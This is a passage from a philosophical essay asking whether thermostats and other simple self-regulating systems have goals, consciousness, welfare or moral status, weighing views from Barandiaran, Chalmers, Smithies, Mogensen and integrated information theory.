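The first two lines are symmetrical because each side affects the other. In the third, the system changes some of the conditions, p, over a time T. Their example is diving off a cliff as opposed to falling off it. The physics of the fall is nearly the same, but the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on rock to dropping through air.

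The thermostat fits these equations if S is the curvature of the coil, E is the room temperature and p is whether the gas valve is open. It doesn't matter that the heat comes from the gas main, because Barandiaran and colleagues, unlike Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, count a bird's gliding as an action on the grounds that small movements of the wings direct it. But they also say that an agent acts as a whole and isn't driven by the isolated working of some local mechanism, which raises a doubt about the thermostat because it is little more than a local mechanism.

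The normativity condition excludes the thermostat more clearly. A thermostat can fail to hold 20 °C, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature, so some norm applies to the thermostat. But according to Barandiaran and colleagues, the norm must come from what the system needs to keep going, and an observer's standard isn't enough. This also explains why they don't count a kitten as the agent when its mother warms it. The warmth meets a norm set by the kitten's own body, but the mother is the one acting. If the kitten slept in a heated room instead, the norm would still come from its body, but the thermostat would do the switching.

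Organisms also do things that don't keep them alive. A Pacific salmon, for example, swims upriver, spawns and dies. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for norms that are only indirectly linked to survival, or that belong to psychological or cultural patterns that sustain themselves. This helps explain a person's devotion to a cause, but it weakens the contrast with machines, because defenders of the view must then say which self-sustaining patterns can be the source of norms. Nahas objects that accounts of this kind concentrate on how a system physically realises intrinsic purpose and allow too little for the variety of goals that explain what organisms do. He prefers to define agents as systems that pursue a way of life, which for a salmon includes the journey upriver.

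### The flame and the frost guard

A candle flame, unlike a thermostat, maintains itself. Its heat melts the wax and turns it to vapour, which burns and produces more heat, while the rising gas draws in fresh air. The flame exists only as long as this process continues. Jonas said that organisms, too, have to keep going in order to exist, but hardly anyone would say that a flame has a goal.

The philosopher Mark Bickhard uses the flame to distinguish two kinds of self-maintenance. The flame helps keep itself burning but can't change what it does when conditions change. A bacterium can, since it keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it is rising and tumbles to change direction when the concentration isn't. The flame also lacks Di Paolo's adaptivity, because it does nothing to delay going out as its wax runs low.

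Many old gas furnaces have a thermocouple, a junction of two metals that generates a current when heated, in the pilot flame. The current holds open the valve that supplies the pilot's gas, so the flame maintains its own fuel supply. If the flame weakens too much, the current can no longer hold the valve open, and the valve shuts and puts the flame out. This protects the occupants from leaking gas, but for the flame it is the opposite of adaptivity, because the device cuts off the fuel just when the flame is failing.

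It is easy to design a device that looks after itself better than an ordinary thermostat does. A frost guard, for example, could consist of a thermostat and a small electric heater in a box that also holds a water pipe. The heater comes on at 4 °C and goes off at 6 °C. The guard's own circuit board is in the box too, and if it cools to −10 °C, it cracks and the guard stops working permanently.

The equation for the heated room also describes this box. In this example, it is −20 °C outside, the box loses heat at a rate of k = 1 per hour, and the heater supplies h = 30 °C per hour. In normal operation, the heater is on for about 24 minutes and then off for about 5. If its fuse blows when the box is at 4 °C, the temperature falls to −10 °C in ln(24/10) hours, or about 53 minutes. If someone replaces the fuse after 40 minutes, the box is at about −8 °C, and the guard warms it up again. If they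 take an hour, the board has already cracked, and replacing the fuse doesn't help.

The guard therefore has something like a stake in its own activity, because it would break if it stayed inactive on a night like this. The table compares it with other cases. Barandiaran and colleagues give the first three verdicts, and the others follow from applying their conditions.

| System | Does it define itself as an individual? | Is it the active source? | Does the norm come from the system? |
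|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Household thermostat | No | By the equations, yes | No |
| Candle flame | Arguably | No | Arguably |
| Frost guard | No, it protects parts it didn't make | By the equations, yes | Arguably |

A defender of the view will say that the guard only protects parts that somebody else made. In July the circuit board would last without any help, whereas a bacterium's parts decay constantly and the bacterium has to replace them. The difference is real, but it is less clear why goals should depend on it. If what matters is that failure would destroy the system, protecting a part seems to count as much as making a new one. The defender can reply that without self-production there is no self for the heating to benefit, only a collection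 of parts that people have put in a box, but the argument then depends on individuality rather than on whether failure would destroy the system.

Self-maintenance could at most give the guard a goal of avoiding severe cold, and the set point would still be the owner's goal. The guard survives as long as the box stays above −10 °C, so the owner could raise the set point from 5 °C to 8 °C to protect the pipe without making the guard meaningfully safer. The guard's stake in avoiding severe cold also depends on where it happens to be. An ordinary electronic thermostat would acquire the same stake if someone moved it to a mountain hut cold enough to break it, though nothing inside it would have changed.

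Some theorists would require more than self-maintenance. *A Matter of Time* (2026) objects that persisting and returning to a preferred state are not enough for agency, and it names Barandiaran and colleagues among those who treat them as enough. This is not quite fair to them, because they also require individuality and self-generated norms. *A Matter of Time* looks for a primitive form of anticipation, which the frost guard lacks because it responds only to the present temperature. But a version that checked the weather forecast and started heating early would be easy to build, so a defender of this criterion would have to explain why that kind of anticipation doesn't count.

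### Consequences that nobody else can take over

A more recent proposal turns on whether a replacement could take over a system's consequences. Khadangi (2026), in *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a September preprint that is not peer reviewed, asks which physical processes could be subjects of experience. That is a different question from which things have goals, but it raises the same problem about thermostats. Khadangi notes that many things affect their own futures: a falling stone changes where it can land, and a thermostat changes the temperature it will next detect. He therefore sets four conditions:

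- Each state of the process must arise from earlier ones through an unbroken physical chain.
- The process must itself settle which of several alternatives happens.
- The result must affect how the same process settles later alternatives.
- The consequences must stay within that one history, so that no copy or substitute can bear them in its place.

Khadangi conjectures that a system is a minimal subject of experience if and only if it meets all four conditions. He says that a conventional thermostat fails because its switching need not rebuild the organisation that produces later switching. If someone replaced it with an equivalent unit, the temperature control would continue, and the thermostat has no accumulated history to interrupt.

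The swap is less decisive than it looks, because Khadangi himself holds that even an exact copy of a process doesn't take over its history. In 12 trials, he saved the state of a language model, ended the process running it, and started a new one from the saved state. The new process reproduced the computation exactly, yet by his conditions it didn't continue the first one's history. By the same reasoning, a replacement thermostat doesn't inherit the old one's past, including the wear on its contacts. If a thing were disqualified because an equivalent could replace it, a person with a perfect duplicate would be disqualified too.

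The exclusion must therefore depend on the third condition. But Khadangi allows brief changes to meet that condition, including changes in bodily state or available resources. A thermostat seems to meet it, since closing the contacts warms the coil that will later open them. The condition as he states it does not require a system to rebuild the organisation that does the switching.

The frost guard comes closer to qualifying than the thermostat on either reading, because whether it heats tonight determines whether its circuit will work tomorrow. If it met all four conditions, it would be a minimal subject of experience under Khadangi's conjecture. He accepts this kind of result for bacteria and simple controllers that meet the conditions, and will not add a complexity threshold to exclude them without independent evidence for one.

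### The good of plants and machines

Some environmental philosophers argue that organisms matter morally because they look after themselves. In *Respect for Nature* (1986), Paul Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the cyberneticists) called every organism a teleological centre of life, meaning a unified system of activities directed at its own preservation and well-being. He argued that every organism therefore has a good of its own, whether or not it is conscious, and that people owe it respect.

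The idea depends on a distinction between having an interest in something and taking an interest in it. A smoker may have an interest in quitting even if she doesn't care about quitting. Similarly, drought can be bad for an oak even though the oak has no attitude to rain. A plant's good also seems to be distinct from ours, since weedkiller is useful to gardeners because it is bad for weeds.

Taylor excluded machines because he held that their goals derive from the people who build them, while an organism's goals are original to it. Gary Varner gave a more exact account in *In Nature's Interests?* (1998). Roughly, an organism has an interest in its parts performing their biological functions, and something a part does is its function if the organism has the part because doing that helped its ancestors survive and reproduce. An oak thus has an interest in its roots drawing up water. A thermostat's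 coil is not a product of natural selection, so on Varner's account the thermostat has no interest in what the coil does.

John Basl and Ronald Sandler argued in 2013 against this distinction between organisms and artefacts. They agree that a history of selection is the best basis for a plant's good, because it explains why the plant's processes count as directed at growth and reproduction and not at, say, becoming compost. But they see no good reason to count only natural selection. An organism that scientists designed in a laboratory would seem to have a good of its own, and if selection by a designer is enough for that organism, it is enough for artefacts too. A thermostat's coil, for example, was selected by a designer because coils of that type bend with temperature.

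Cultivated plants are a problem for the reply that a thermostat involves only its designer's aims. Growers selected seedless bananas for their own benefit and have to propagate them by hand, but a fungus that rots the plant seems as bad for it as for a wild banana. A better reply is that things can be good or bad for a plant because it maintains itself, not because it was selected. This excludes the household thermostat, which does not maintain itself. But it also implies that fresh air is good for a candle flame, unless the theory also requires adaptive regulation, in which case the frost guard becomes the difficult case.

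How much it would matter if thermostats had a good of their own depends on what follows from having one. Taylor thought that all organisms have equal inherent worth, so adding thermostats to that group would be alarming on his view. Varner ranked interests that rest only on biological function below those that rest on desires, so including thermostats would be much less alarming on his.

Basl applied a similar ranking to machines in 2014. He argued that people should treat current machines as if they lacked psychological interests, which depend on attitudes, but that machines might have "teleo interests" in doing what their makers designed them to do. He thought people could still ignore teleo interests. Using a machine for its intended purpose usually satisfies them, although a driver who brakes too hard uses the brakes as intended and still wears them out. When teleo interests conflict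 with the interests of beings that have attitudes, the interests of those beings take priority.

On this account, an open window may not even be bad for a thermostat. If the thermostat's function is to close the contacts in the cold, it still works perfectly with the window open, and dust on the contacts is a greater threat to it than a draught. If its function is to keep the room warm, an open window does frustrate its interest, but anyone's wish for fresh air is reason enough to leave the window open. In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl went further and used the parallel with artefacts to argue that if the case for the oak's moral status is no better than the case for the thermostat's, people should stop thinking that they owe the oak anything for its own sake.

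## The view that only conscious preferences count

Sentientism is the view that only beings capable of conscious experience have moral status. If an oak has no better claim to moral status than a thermostat, sentientists can explain why neither has any. Both presumably feel nothing, so nothing matters to them. Sentientists can therefore accept McCarthy's generous description of the thermostat without granting it moral status. The device may prefer 20 °C to 15 °C in some thin sense, but it is no worse off when someone opens a window in winter.

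### Preferences without weight

It isn't obvious why a preference has to be conscious to count, but one possible reason concerns its strength. Anyone who weighs one being's preferences against another's needs to know how strong they are, and we might measure a preference's strength by how forcefully it draws its owner's attention when it is at stake. A woman may rarely think about her wish to stay alive, but it takes over her attention when a car swerves towards her. A thermostat can't attend to anything, so by this measure its preference for 20 °C has zero strength and doesn't count.

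This argument needs a link between attention and consciousness, and Michael Graziano's attention schema theory offers one. As *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) summarises the theory, a conscious system must have both attention and an internal model of its attention, which it uses to control that attention.

However, people need to focus partly because they can't process everything at once. A machine that could pursue all its goals in parallel might have no use for attention, and on this view its preferences would have no strength, however much it did to satisfy them. It seems odd that our wishes should count because of a limit on our processing. A defender could answer that a useful capacity can grow out of a limitation, as flight might have evolved in animals that were too slow to run from predators. Even if so, we would still need a reason to measure strength by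 attention and not, for example, by what someone would give up to get what they want.

### Vulcans and Blobs

Sentientists disagree about which kind of experience is needed for moral status. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks any kind is enough. In his 2022 book *Reality+*, he imagines Vulcans, conscious beings who perceive and think but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. They are inspired by Spock from *Star Trek*, although Spock does have some feelings. Vulcans still have goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them. Chalmers contrasts them with zombies, which behave like conscious beings but have no experience. He would steer a runaway trolley into five zombies to save one conscious human, but he thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour on the way to work.

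In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies agrees with Chalmers about zombies but argues that Vulcans have no moral status either. He holds that moral status requires affective consciousness, the capacity to feel positively or negatively about something. He shares the intuition that killing the Vulcan would be monstrous, but points out that it would also be monstrous to destroy a rainforest or a great painting for convenience. Neither has moral status, though each matters morally because beings with moral status value it.

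That explanation works less well for a planet of Vulcans that nobody else has ever heard of. Many people would still think it wrong to destroy the planet to save an hour. Smithies could say that consciousness is valuable in itself, just as he thinks a beautiful world would be valuable even if nobody ever saw it. Destroying the Vulcans would then destroy something valuable without harming or wronging them.

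Smithies separates the value of consciousness from its value *for* someone by imagining the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor. It has sensations and simple thoughts, such as that something is red, but it can't act and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. We can't benefit the Blob by moving red things closer to it, so Smithies finds it implausible that anything is good or bad for it. Chalmers could reply that losing consciousness would be bad for the Blob, but Smithies says he would not prefer a future of hearing only a single monotonous sound to a permanent coma.

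### Smithies's argument from desire

Smithies doesn't want to rest his case on imaginary creatures, so he also asks why sentientism should be true. The answer would be easy if experiences were the only things that could be good for anyone, but he accepts Robert Nozick's objection to that view. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Two people could have identical experiences but differ in how well their lives were going if one lived in the real world and the machine deceived the other. If friendship and achievement can be good for someone apart from how they feel, sentientists have to explain why a zombie couldn't benefit from them.

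Smithies's explanation has three premises:

1. Things can go well or badly for a being only if it desires some things for their own sake.
2. Every such desire gives its owner a reason to act.
3. A desire gives a reason only by disposing its owner to feel attracted or averse to something.

It follows that things can go well or badly only for beings that can have such feelings. Smithies assumes that these are also the only beings with moral status. Mogensen, who argues that there could be unconscious welfare subjects, would reject the conclusion.

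The argument relies heavily on the second premise. Quinn's man who turns on every radio he finds off has no reason to do so, and the second premise implies that he has no desire to either. Smithies stipulates that the man acts on his beliefs, so he wouldn't press a switch if he thought it would set off a bomb. A thermostat would close its contacts whatever they were wired to. If the man's disposition isn't enough for a desire, the thermostat's certainly isn't.

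Smith, who is willing to call the man's urge a desire, would reject the second premise. The premise also has the surprising implication that a Vulcan who spends forty years trying to cure a disease never wanted to cure it. She seems unlike a man with a pointless urge, because she can explain why the disease is bad. Smithies replies that a belief about what is good gives someone a reason only if it is justified, and then it merely passes on whatever reason justified it. Even if the Vulcan has an excellent reason to cure the disease, that reason may concern only what is good for the patients, not for her.

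Both kinds of sentientism deny moral status to a thermostat that experiences nothing. If a thermostat had a bare sensation of cold, with nothing unpleasant about it, it would have some moral status on Chalmers's view but none on Smithies's. Chalmers takes the possibility of such a thermostat seriously.

### What it is like to be a thermostat

The philosopher Dan Lloyd tried to understand consciousness by studying very simple networks of artificial neurons. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers suggested, partly in jest, that Lloyd should have gone further and asked what it is like to be a thermostat. A thermostat also takes an input, transforms it and produces an output, and it represents the distinction between hot and cold.

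Chalmers asked because he had looked for the kind of processing that experience requires and found no requirement that was both plausible and demanding. The ability to report an experience is too strict a requirement, because dogs and cats seem to have experiences. The ability to think about one's own experiences also seems unnecessary, since we can see things at the edge of our vision without thinking about seeing them. The most essential part of human colour vision seems to be that the brain draws certain distinctions and makes the results available for controlling behaviour, which a very simple system could also do.

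Requiring complexity does not help either; in Chalmers's view, it "simply slides over the problem". Life requires complexity only because adaptation and reproduction require it. As with preferences, anyone who requires complexity would still have to name the property it makes possible.

Chalmers also argued that Lloyd's models don't explain experience. They might explain how a system distinguishes hot from cold, but not why any experience should accompany the distinction. Adding more units to the network would give us a better explanation of what the system can do, but still wouldn't explain why it would experience anything.

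In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) proposes that experience might accompany information wherever a physical system carries it. His thermostat has three information states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action, so it would have three kinds of experience. He compares them to seeing only black, white or grey, but adds that even this comparison suggests too much structure. The thermostat would have at most something like an "unarticulated 'flash' of experience", without thought or self-awareness.

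Chalmers's main argument begins with people and moves down through dogs, mice, fish and slugs to thermostats. At each step, the system makes fewer distinctions, and it seems natural to suppose that its experience gets simpler too. If experience stops somewhere, either it stops abruptly or it fades faster than perception does, leaving some animals with rich perception and hardly any experience. Chalmers finds both possibilities less natural than supposing that experience continues all the way down. He also thinks it would be odd if a system of *n* parts had no experience and one of *n* + 1 parts did. Baldness has no sharp boundary, but Chalmers doubts that it can be vague whether a system has any experience.

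A sharp boundary wouldn't have to be arbitrary, though. A tiny movement of a thermostat's coil can start the furnace, because it closes a circuit. Similarly, one more connection in a brain might complete some structure that experience requires. But anyone who believes in such a boundary should be able to say what that structure is.

Chalmers answers several reasons for dismissing the idea that a thermostat might have experiences. We can explain a thermostat completely without mentioning experience, but he thinks we could do the same for a brain if we understood it fully. People build thermostats without putting consciousness into them, but parents don't add consciousness to a child as a separate ingredient either. He also thinks it's a mistake to look for a little subject inside the device, since there isn't one inside a brain.

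Chalmers is tentative about whether thermostats have experience. He says he is much more confident that experience is something over and above the physical than that it is everywhere. Thermostats might have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences but could combine to form them. Experience might also accompany only some information, perhaps information that a system amplifies so that it has large effects, and this restriction might exclude thermostats. Chalmers suspects that there is some such restriction but that thermostats may still meet it. He also leaves open whether a thermostat could have any experience while in a constant state.

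Even if Chalmers's proposal is right, it doesn't follow that the thermostat consciously prefers 20 °C. The proposal implies that the thermostat's three states would feel different, but not that any would feel better than another. If none did, opening a window would only replace one experience with another. Someone who thinks all consciousness is good for the being that has it might have a reason not to destroy the thermostat, but no reason to shut the window.

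### The small network argument

Simple systems are also a problem for scientific theories of consciousness. In *Consciousness & the small network argument*, Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) claimed that for each leading model, some tiny network meets the conditions for consciousness, although hardly anyone would call it conscious. One of their examples is the thermostat, which they describe as a sensory neuron connected to an output neuron that controls the heater.

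Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2020) extended the argument in *Hard criteria for empirical theories of consciousness*, a review of 13 theories. These include global workspace theory, on which information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, and higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious when its owner represents being in it. The last two rows of the table come from this review and the others from the 2007 paper.

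| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small network that has it |
|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals also travel back | Two neurons, each connected to the other |
| Synchronised firing | Three interconnected neurons |
| A closed loop of perception and action | A thermostat |
| Competition in which one signal wins | Seven neurons: three competitors, three inputs and one that sets sensitivity |
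| Complexity, as Tononi and Edelman defined it in 1998 | Nine neurons in three loosely linked groups |
| A global workspace | Two outer neurons and a small recurrent centre |
| Higher-order representation, in its simplest form | Any two-stage computation |

The nine-neuron network is a reply to the view that requiring complexity will exclude small systems. Tononi and Edelman required, for consciousness, a cluster of neurons with strong internal connections and a large repertoire of states. Herzog and colleagues let each neuron have 2^p possible states, described by *p* binary digits. The three neurons in a group agree on the first digit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, on the second in 50, on the third in 25, and so on. The total time is 200 × (1 − 1/2^p) milliseconds, which is always less than 200, so the number of states can be made arbitrarily large without adding neurons.

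Requiring a large number of neurons does not help either, because a chain of ten billion, each connected only to its neighbours, seems no more likely to be conscious than a chain of three. Requiring attention has the same problem, because a second small group of neurons can provide it through one extra input. This is also a problem for weighing preferences by attention. If attention is simply the amplification of one signal over others, a slightly more elaborate thermostat could have it.

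A theorist can avoid the small network argument by describing the required process more richly, but then it becomes unclear which systems have that process. Doerig and colleagues illustrate this with higher-order theory. If a higher-order "thought" is just a second stage of computation, the theory implies that very simple programs are conscious. If it means the kind of thought people have, the theory no longer implies this, but we also can't use it to determine which animals or machines have anything equivalent. Either way, the theory gives no good reason to exclude the thermostat.

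### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004, gives a definite answer to whether a small system has experience. It starts from features that supposedly belong to every experience, such as unity, and derives a measure, Φ (phi), of how unified a physical system is. According to the theory, a system has experience if its Φ is greater than zero and no overlapping system has a higher value.

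A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose units A and B can each be on or off, and each copies the other's last state. If A is on now, B will certainly be on next. If someone cuts the connection from A to B and feeds B random signals instead, the probability that B will be on next falls from 1 to ½. This is a loss of log₂(1 ÷ ½), or one bit of information. Cutting the connection from B to A also loses one bit, so any division of the system loses information.

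When a photodiode, which detects light, is connected to a buzzer, it affects the buzzer but the buzzer does not affect it. Blocking influence from the buzzer to the photodiode therefore changes nothing. Φ depends on the cut that changes the system least, so for this system it is zero. The full measure is more elaborate, but according to Doerig and colleagues it is always zero for systems in which influence runs only one way, and above zero for systems in which it also runs back. Defenders of the theory accept that two neurons connected in both directions are conscious.

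If a thermostat is just a sensor connected to a switch, its Φ is zero. But in a bimetallic thermostat, the coil moves the contacts, and the magnet on the contacts also holds the coil in place. If there is an anticipator, closing the contacts also warms the coil. If we treat the coil and the contacts as two units, they influence each other, so Φ should be above zero. The furnace and the room form a larger loop with the thermostat, so the experience might belong to the whole heating system instead. To apply the theory, someone would have to calculate whether the thermostat or the whole system has the higher Φ.

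This makes the thermostat's consciousness depend on details that don't affect how well it heats a room. An engineer could build a device without such a loop that switched at nearly the same moments, and its Φ would be zero. Doerig and colleagues make a similar point about people. A one-way network can imitate a recurrent one arbitrarily closely, so it could give the same answers in any experiment. They conclude that no experiment could confirm that recurrence matters.

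Albantakis (2025), in *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*, defends the theory by pointing out that healthy adults know from their own experience that their reports are true. The theory can explain facts about these adults, such as why the cerebellum contributes nothing to their experience although it has more neurons than the cortex. She argues that if the theory explains human consciousness well enough, we should accept what it implies about simpler systems. That is reasonable, but nobody can check a prediction about a thermostat against first-hand reports.

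### Accepting small minds or adding conditions

Albantakis thinks that every complete theory of consciousness will have to count some minimal system as conscious. She considers it unscientific to add a size or complexity threshold that explains nothing and only serves to avoid an uncomfortable result. *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures* (2023) accepts the same consequence for its own theory. A small network can have limited consciousness under that theory if it has the right organisation. This organisation includes estimating future value and learning actions, so an ordinary thermostat doesn't have it.

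If a network of three neurons can be conscious, a human brain may contain billions of conscious parts, and it is hard to explain why each person seems to have only one consciousness. Integrated information theory deals with this by counting as conscious only the system with the highest Φ among those that overlap. Albantakis notes that global workspace theory has no comparable rule.

*A Case for AI Consciousness* (2024), which defends the idea that some artificial agents might be conscious, gives the argument less weight. It points out that simplicity is a virtue in a theory, and that simple systems will naturally find it easy to meet simple conditions. It recommends judging any further condition by whether it is plausible and whether the study of consciousness gives us a reason to add it. This is a better test than whether the condition excludes thermostats.

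The blog post *Hard criteria for theories of consciousness?* (2020) objects that many theories of consciousness are meant to explain why brain-like systems are conscious, so testing them on a handful of neurons is unfair. This protects the theories, but it also means that a sentientist can't use them to determine whether a thermostat is conscious, because they apply only to brain-like systems.

### The thermostat as a control case

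Some recent work assumes that thermostats are unconscious and uses them to test other claims. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) discusses Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's theorem that every good regulator must contain a model of what it regulates. A thermostat regulates temperature well, so by this theorem it contains a model, but "no one concludes it is conscious". Containing a model therefore can't be enough for consciousness. "No one" is an exaggeration, since Chalmers comes close to concluding that thermostats are conscious.

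*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) uses the thermostat to show that comparing a reading with a target is not enough for the kind of self-monitoring it studies. It therefore also distinguishes learned targets from those specified from outside. This excludes the thermostat, but we would need a further reason to think that a target's origin has anything to do with experience.

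*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) combines 37 indicators of consciousness into a single probability. It grants the thermostat two of them "with considerable charity", for scaling its responses appropriately and maintaining something like homeostasis. The resulting probability is 0.000 to three decimal places, compared with 0.397 from an optimist's assessment of a large language model and 0.005 from a sceptic's. The thermostat serves to check that the method gives sensible answers. If it had scored 0.4, the natural response would have been to correct the method, so its near-zero score adds little to the case against thermostat experience.

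### Whether the problem has moved

The puzzle about preference arises again for consciousness. Many theories give sufficient conditions for consciousness that a thermostat, or something nearly as simple, would meet, yet hardly anyone believes that such a thing is conscious.

This view still makes some progress. Once we know how a thermostat works, it is hard to see what further fact could settle whether its set point is a preference. But most people who believe in consciousness think there is a further fact about whether the thermostat feels anything, even if we can't discover it. They also have a clear reason to care about that fact, since pain matters to the one who feels it in a way that the bending of a coil doesn't seem to matter to a thermostat. By contrast, it's unclear why it should matter morally whether one rule or several explain a system's behaviour.

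Smithies's version also makes the thermostat less likely to qualify, because it would need to have feelings about the temperature, not just experience it. Khadangi likewise holds that a minimal subject of experience need not suffer as people do. But a theory of feeling could also be too broad. If displeasure were just a signal that some variable had left its proper range, the thermostat's bending coil would produce displeasure at 19.5 °C.

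A sentientist doesn't need a finished theory of consciousness to doubt that thermostats feel anything. People and other mammals, the clearest cases of beings with feelings, have nervous systems, learn from what happens to them and protect injured parts of their bodies. A thermostat has none of these features, so it probably lacks whichever ones matter. This is a good reason not to worry that leaving a window open frustrates a thermostat, but it offers much less guidance about a being that has some of the features and lacks others.

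## The view that unconscious desires can count

Some philosophers think that a being with no capacity for experience could still be better or worse off, and could matter morally, because of what it wants. Unlike sentientists, they can't exclude the thermostat just because it presumably feels nothing. They must either find another reason to exclude it or accept that it counts.

### From desire to welfare

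The desire-fulfilment theory of welfare is roughly the view that someone's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Its main rivals are hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter, and objective list theories, on which goods such as knowledge and friendship matter whether or not anyone wants them.

In *AI Wellbeing* (2025), Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini review the reasons for accepting desire satisfaction theory. One is Peter Railton's view that what is good for someone must be something they would find at least somewhat attractive if they were rational and aware. Objective list theories, however, seem to allow that knowledge could benefit a person who has no interest in it at all. Hedonism has trouble with Fred Feldman's example of Stoicus, who wants peace and quiet, not sensory pleasure. He gets exactly what he wants and dies happy, so his life seems to have gone well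 even though it contained no sensory pleasure.

The theory says nothing about consciousness, and most of what people want at any moment is not in their thoughts. Mogensen gives the example of his own wish for a holiday in the Seychelles, which he has even when nothing brings it to mind. This suggests an argument:

1. It is good for someone to have their desires fulfilled.
2. Anything that can have a good of this kind is a welfare subject.
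3. A being could have desires without any capacity for consciousness.

It follows that there could be welfare subjects with no capacity for consciousness. The philosophers Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford accept this conclusion. The argument works even if fulfilled desires are only one good among several, so it also applies to some objective list theories.

If a set point is a desire, then by the same reasoning the thermostat is a welfare subject. Kagan understands preferences as dispositions to act in ways that one believes tend to bring certain things about. A thermostat nearly fits that description if McCarthy was right to ascribe beliefs and a goal to it.

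### Two senses of "want"

Mogensen thinks the conclusion may well be true but that Kagan and Bradford reach it by using "desire" in two senses. In 1990 President George H. W. Bush said he hadn't wanted to accept some of the Democrats' demands but felt he had to in order to reduce the deficit. In one sense he must have wanted to, since he chose to. Mogensen calls this behavioural desire, which requires only that someone is motivated to bring something about. Bush lacked attitudinal desire, which involves finding the prospect pleasing or appealing.

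Mogensen takes the distinction between behavioural and attitudinal desires from Wayne Sumner and Chris Heathwood, who argue that only attitudinal desires affect welfare. Someone might leave the last slice of pizza because they don't want to be the person who takes it. They have done what they most wanted in the behavioural sense, but they have clearly given something up. If fulfilling behavioural desires were enough to make people better off, it would be hard to explain how anyone could knowingly sacrifice their own interests.

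The argument for unconscious welfare subjects now has a gap. Fulfilling a desire is plausibly good for someone if the desire is attitudinal, but behavioural desires are the ones that most obviously need no consciousness. To close the gap, Mogensen has to show that attitudinal desires can be unconscious too.

Mogensen proposes that an attitudinal desire involves a positive affective state towards the thing desired, or a disposition to have one. Affective states include emotions, moods, itches and pains. He points to cases that suggest an emotion can go unfelt, contrary to what many people assume. For example, the driver of an out-of-control car may be too absorbed in steering to notice any fear until the car stops and they see how deeply their fingernails have dug into the wheel.

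Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman looked for emotions that people can't detect even when they try. They showed participants happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly for anyone to notice, then offered them a lemon-lime drink. The faces didn't change how participants said they felt, but they did affect how much thirsty participants poured and drank. Critics reply that the participants may have had conscious feelings that were too slight or too brief to report. It is also hard to believe that such weak reactions affected anyone's welfare.

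Mogensen takes a stronger case from Kagan. A scientist on another planet captures a small robot and is about to cut it open when its mother runs up and begs for its life. The best theory of consciousness implies that these robots feel nothing, but Kagan thinks it would obviously be wrong to continue. He thinks this is because the robots are agents, with preferences about themselves that guide what they do. Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong but rejects this explanation, because corporations also seem to be agents in this sense and hardly anyone reacts this way when a corporation is broken up. He thinks people respond to the robots' emotions. He gives this evidence only limited weight, because it is hard to imagine a desperate mother without imagining that she feels something.

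Mogensen concludes with modest confidence that unconscious emotion could make something a welfare subject. He is considerably more confident that fulfilling a desire benefits someone only if the desire involves something like positive emotion. The second claim excludes the thermostat, because its set point is at most a behavioural desire. Opening a window therefore doesn't harm the thermostat, just as breaking up a company doesn't harm the company.

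This leaves open how much an affective state requires. According to many theories, emotions register changes in the body. Jesse Prinz, for example, argues that fear registers changes such as a faster heartbeat and thereby tracks danger. A thermostat's coil registers its own temperature and thereby tracks the room's, so on a loose reading of these theories, the device might have a crude emotion.

Experiments on fruit flies suggest what a stricter reading could require. When researchers repeatedly passed a shadow overhead to imitate a predator, the flies moved and hopped more with each pass and took tens of seconds to calm down afterward. The number of passes also affected whether starved flies stayed at a food patch or returned to it. Diazepam, a drug that reduces anxiety in people, made flies more willing to explore open spaces. The thermostat has no comparable state. Its response doesn't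 build up over a series of cold nights, and the bend in its coil only opens and closes one pair of contacts.

### Moral status without welfare

In his 2025 paper, Mogensen argues that autonomy can give a being moral status even if it has no welfare. His example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She decides what to do by rational reflection. Her judgements about what is good or right are reasonably accurate, and she acts on them. She understands her options, and nobody has implanted her values by manipulation. Mogensen thinks this is enough to make her autonomous, meaning that she governs herself and is the author of her own thoughts and actions.

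None of this requires Artemis to have emotions. Mogensen argues that on most theories of welfare, a being without affective states can't be better or worse off. Hedonism implies this directly, and he thinks the desire-fulfilment theory does too if "desire" means attitudinal desire. Many of the goods on objective lists, such as loving relationships and the enjoyment of beauty, also involve emotion. So Artemis may be autonomous without being a welfare subject.

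Mogensen argues that people could wrong Artemis even if she had no welfare. It would be wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if she needed the protein, would never notice, and avoided meat for reasons unrelated to her own good. If respect for the housemate's choices doesn't depend on her welfare, it is unclear why Artemis would need welfare to deserve the same respect.

Mogensen also argues that killing a person seems about equally wrong whether they are happy or depressed, which suggests that the loss of future welfare isn't the main reason it is wrong. This would explain why it seems wrong to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a treat. He doubts that consciousness alone could explain why killing is wrong, because a creature as simple as Smithies's Blob would be conscious without obviously mattering much.

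He leaves open whether a being could be autonomous without being conscious. An autonomous agent needs justified beliefs, so this might not be possible if, for instance, perception justifies beliefs only through conscious experience.

The thermostat meets none of the conditions that Artemis meets. Mogensen offers them as sufficient for autonomy, not necessary, so failing them does not prove that the thermostat lacks it. But the thermostat makes no judgements, and whoever last moved the lever chose its target. Mogensen also ties duties of aid to welfare. Someone who asks for money for food has a claim on us that someone who asks for money to give to their church does not, even if they care more about the church. A thermostat with autonomy but no welfare might therefore have a complaint against people who moved its lever, but not against people who let the room get cold.

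### Reasoning towards a goal

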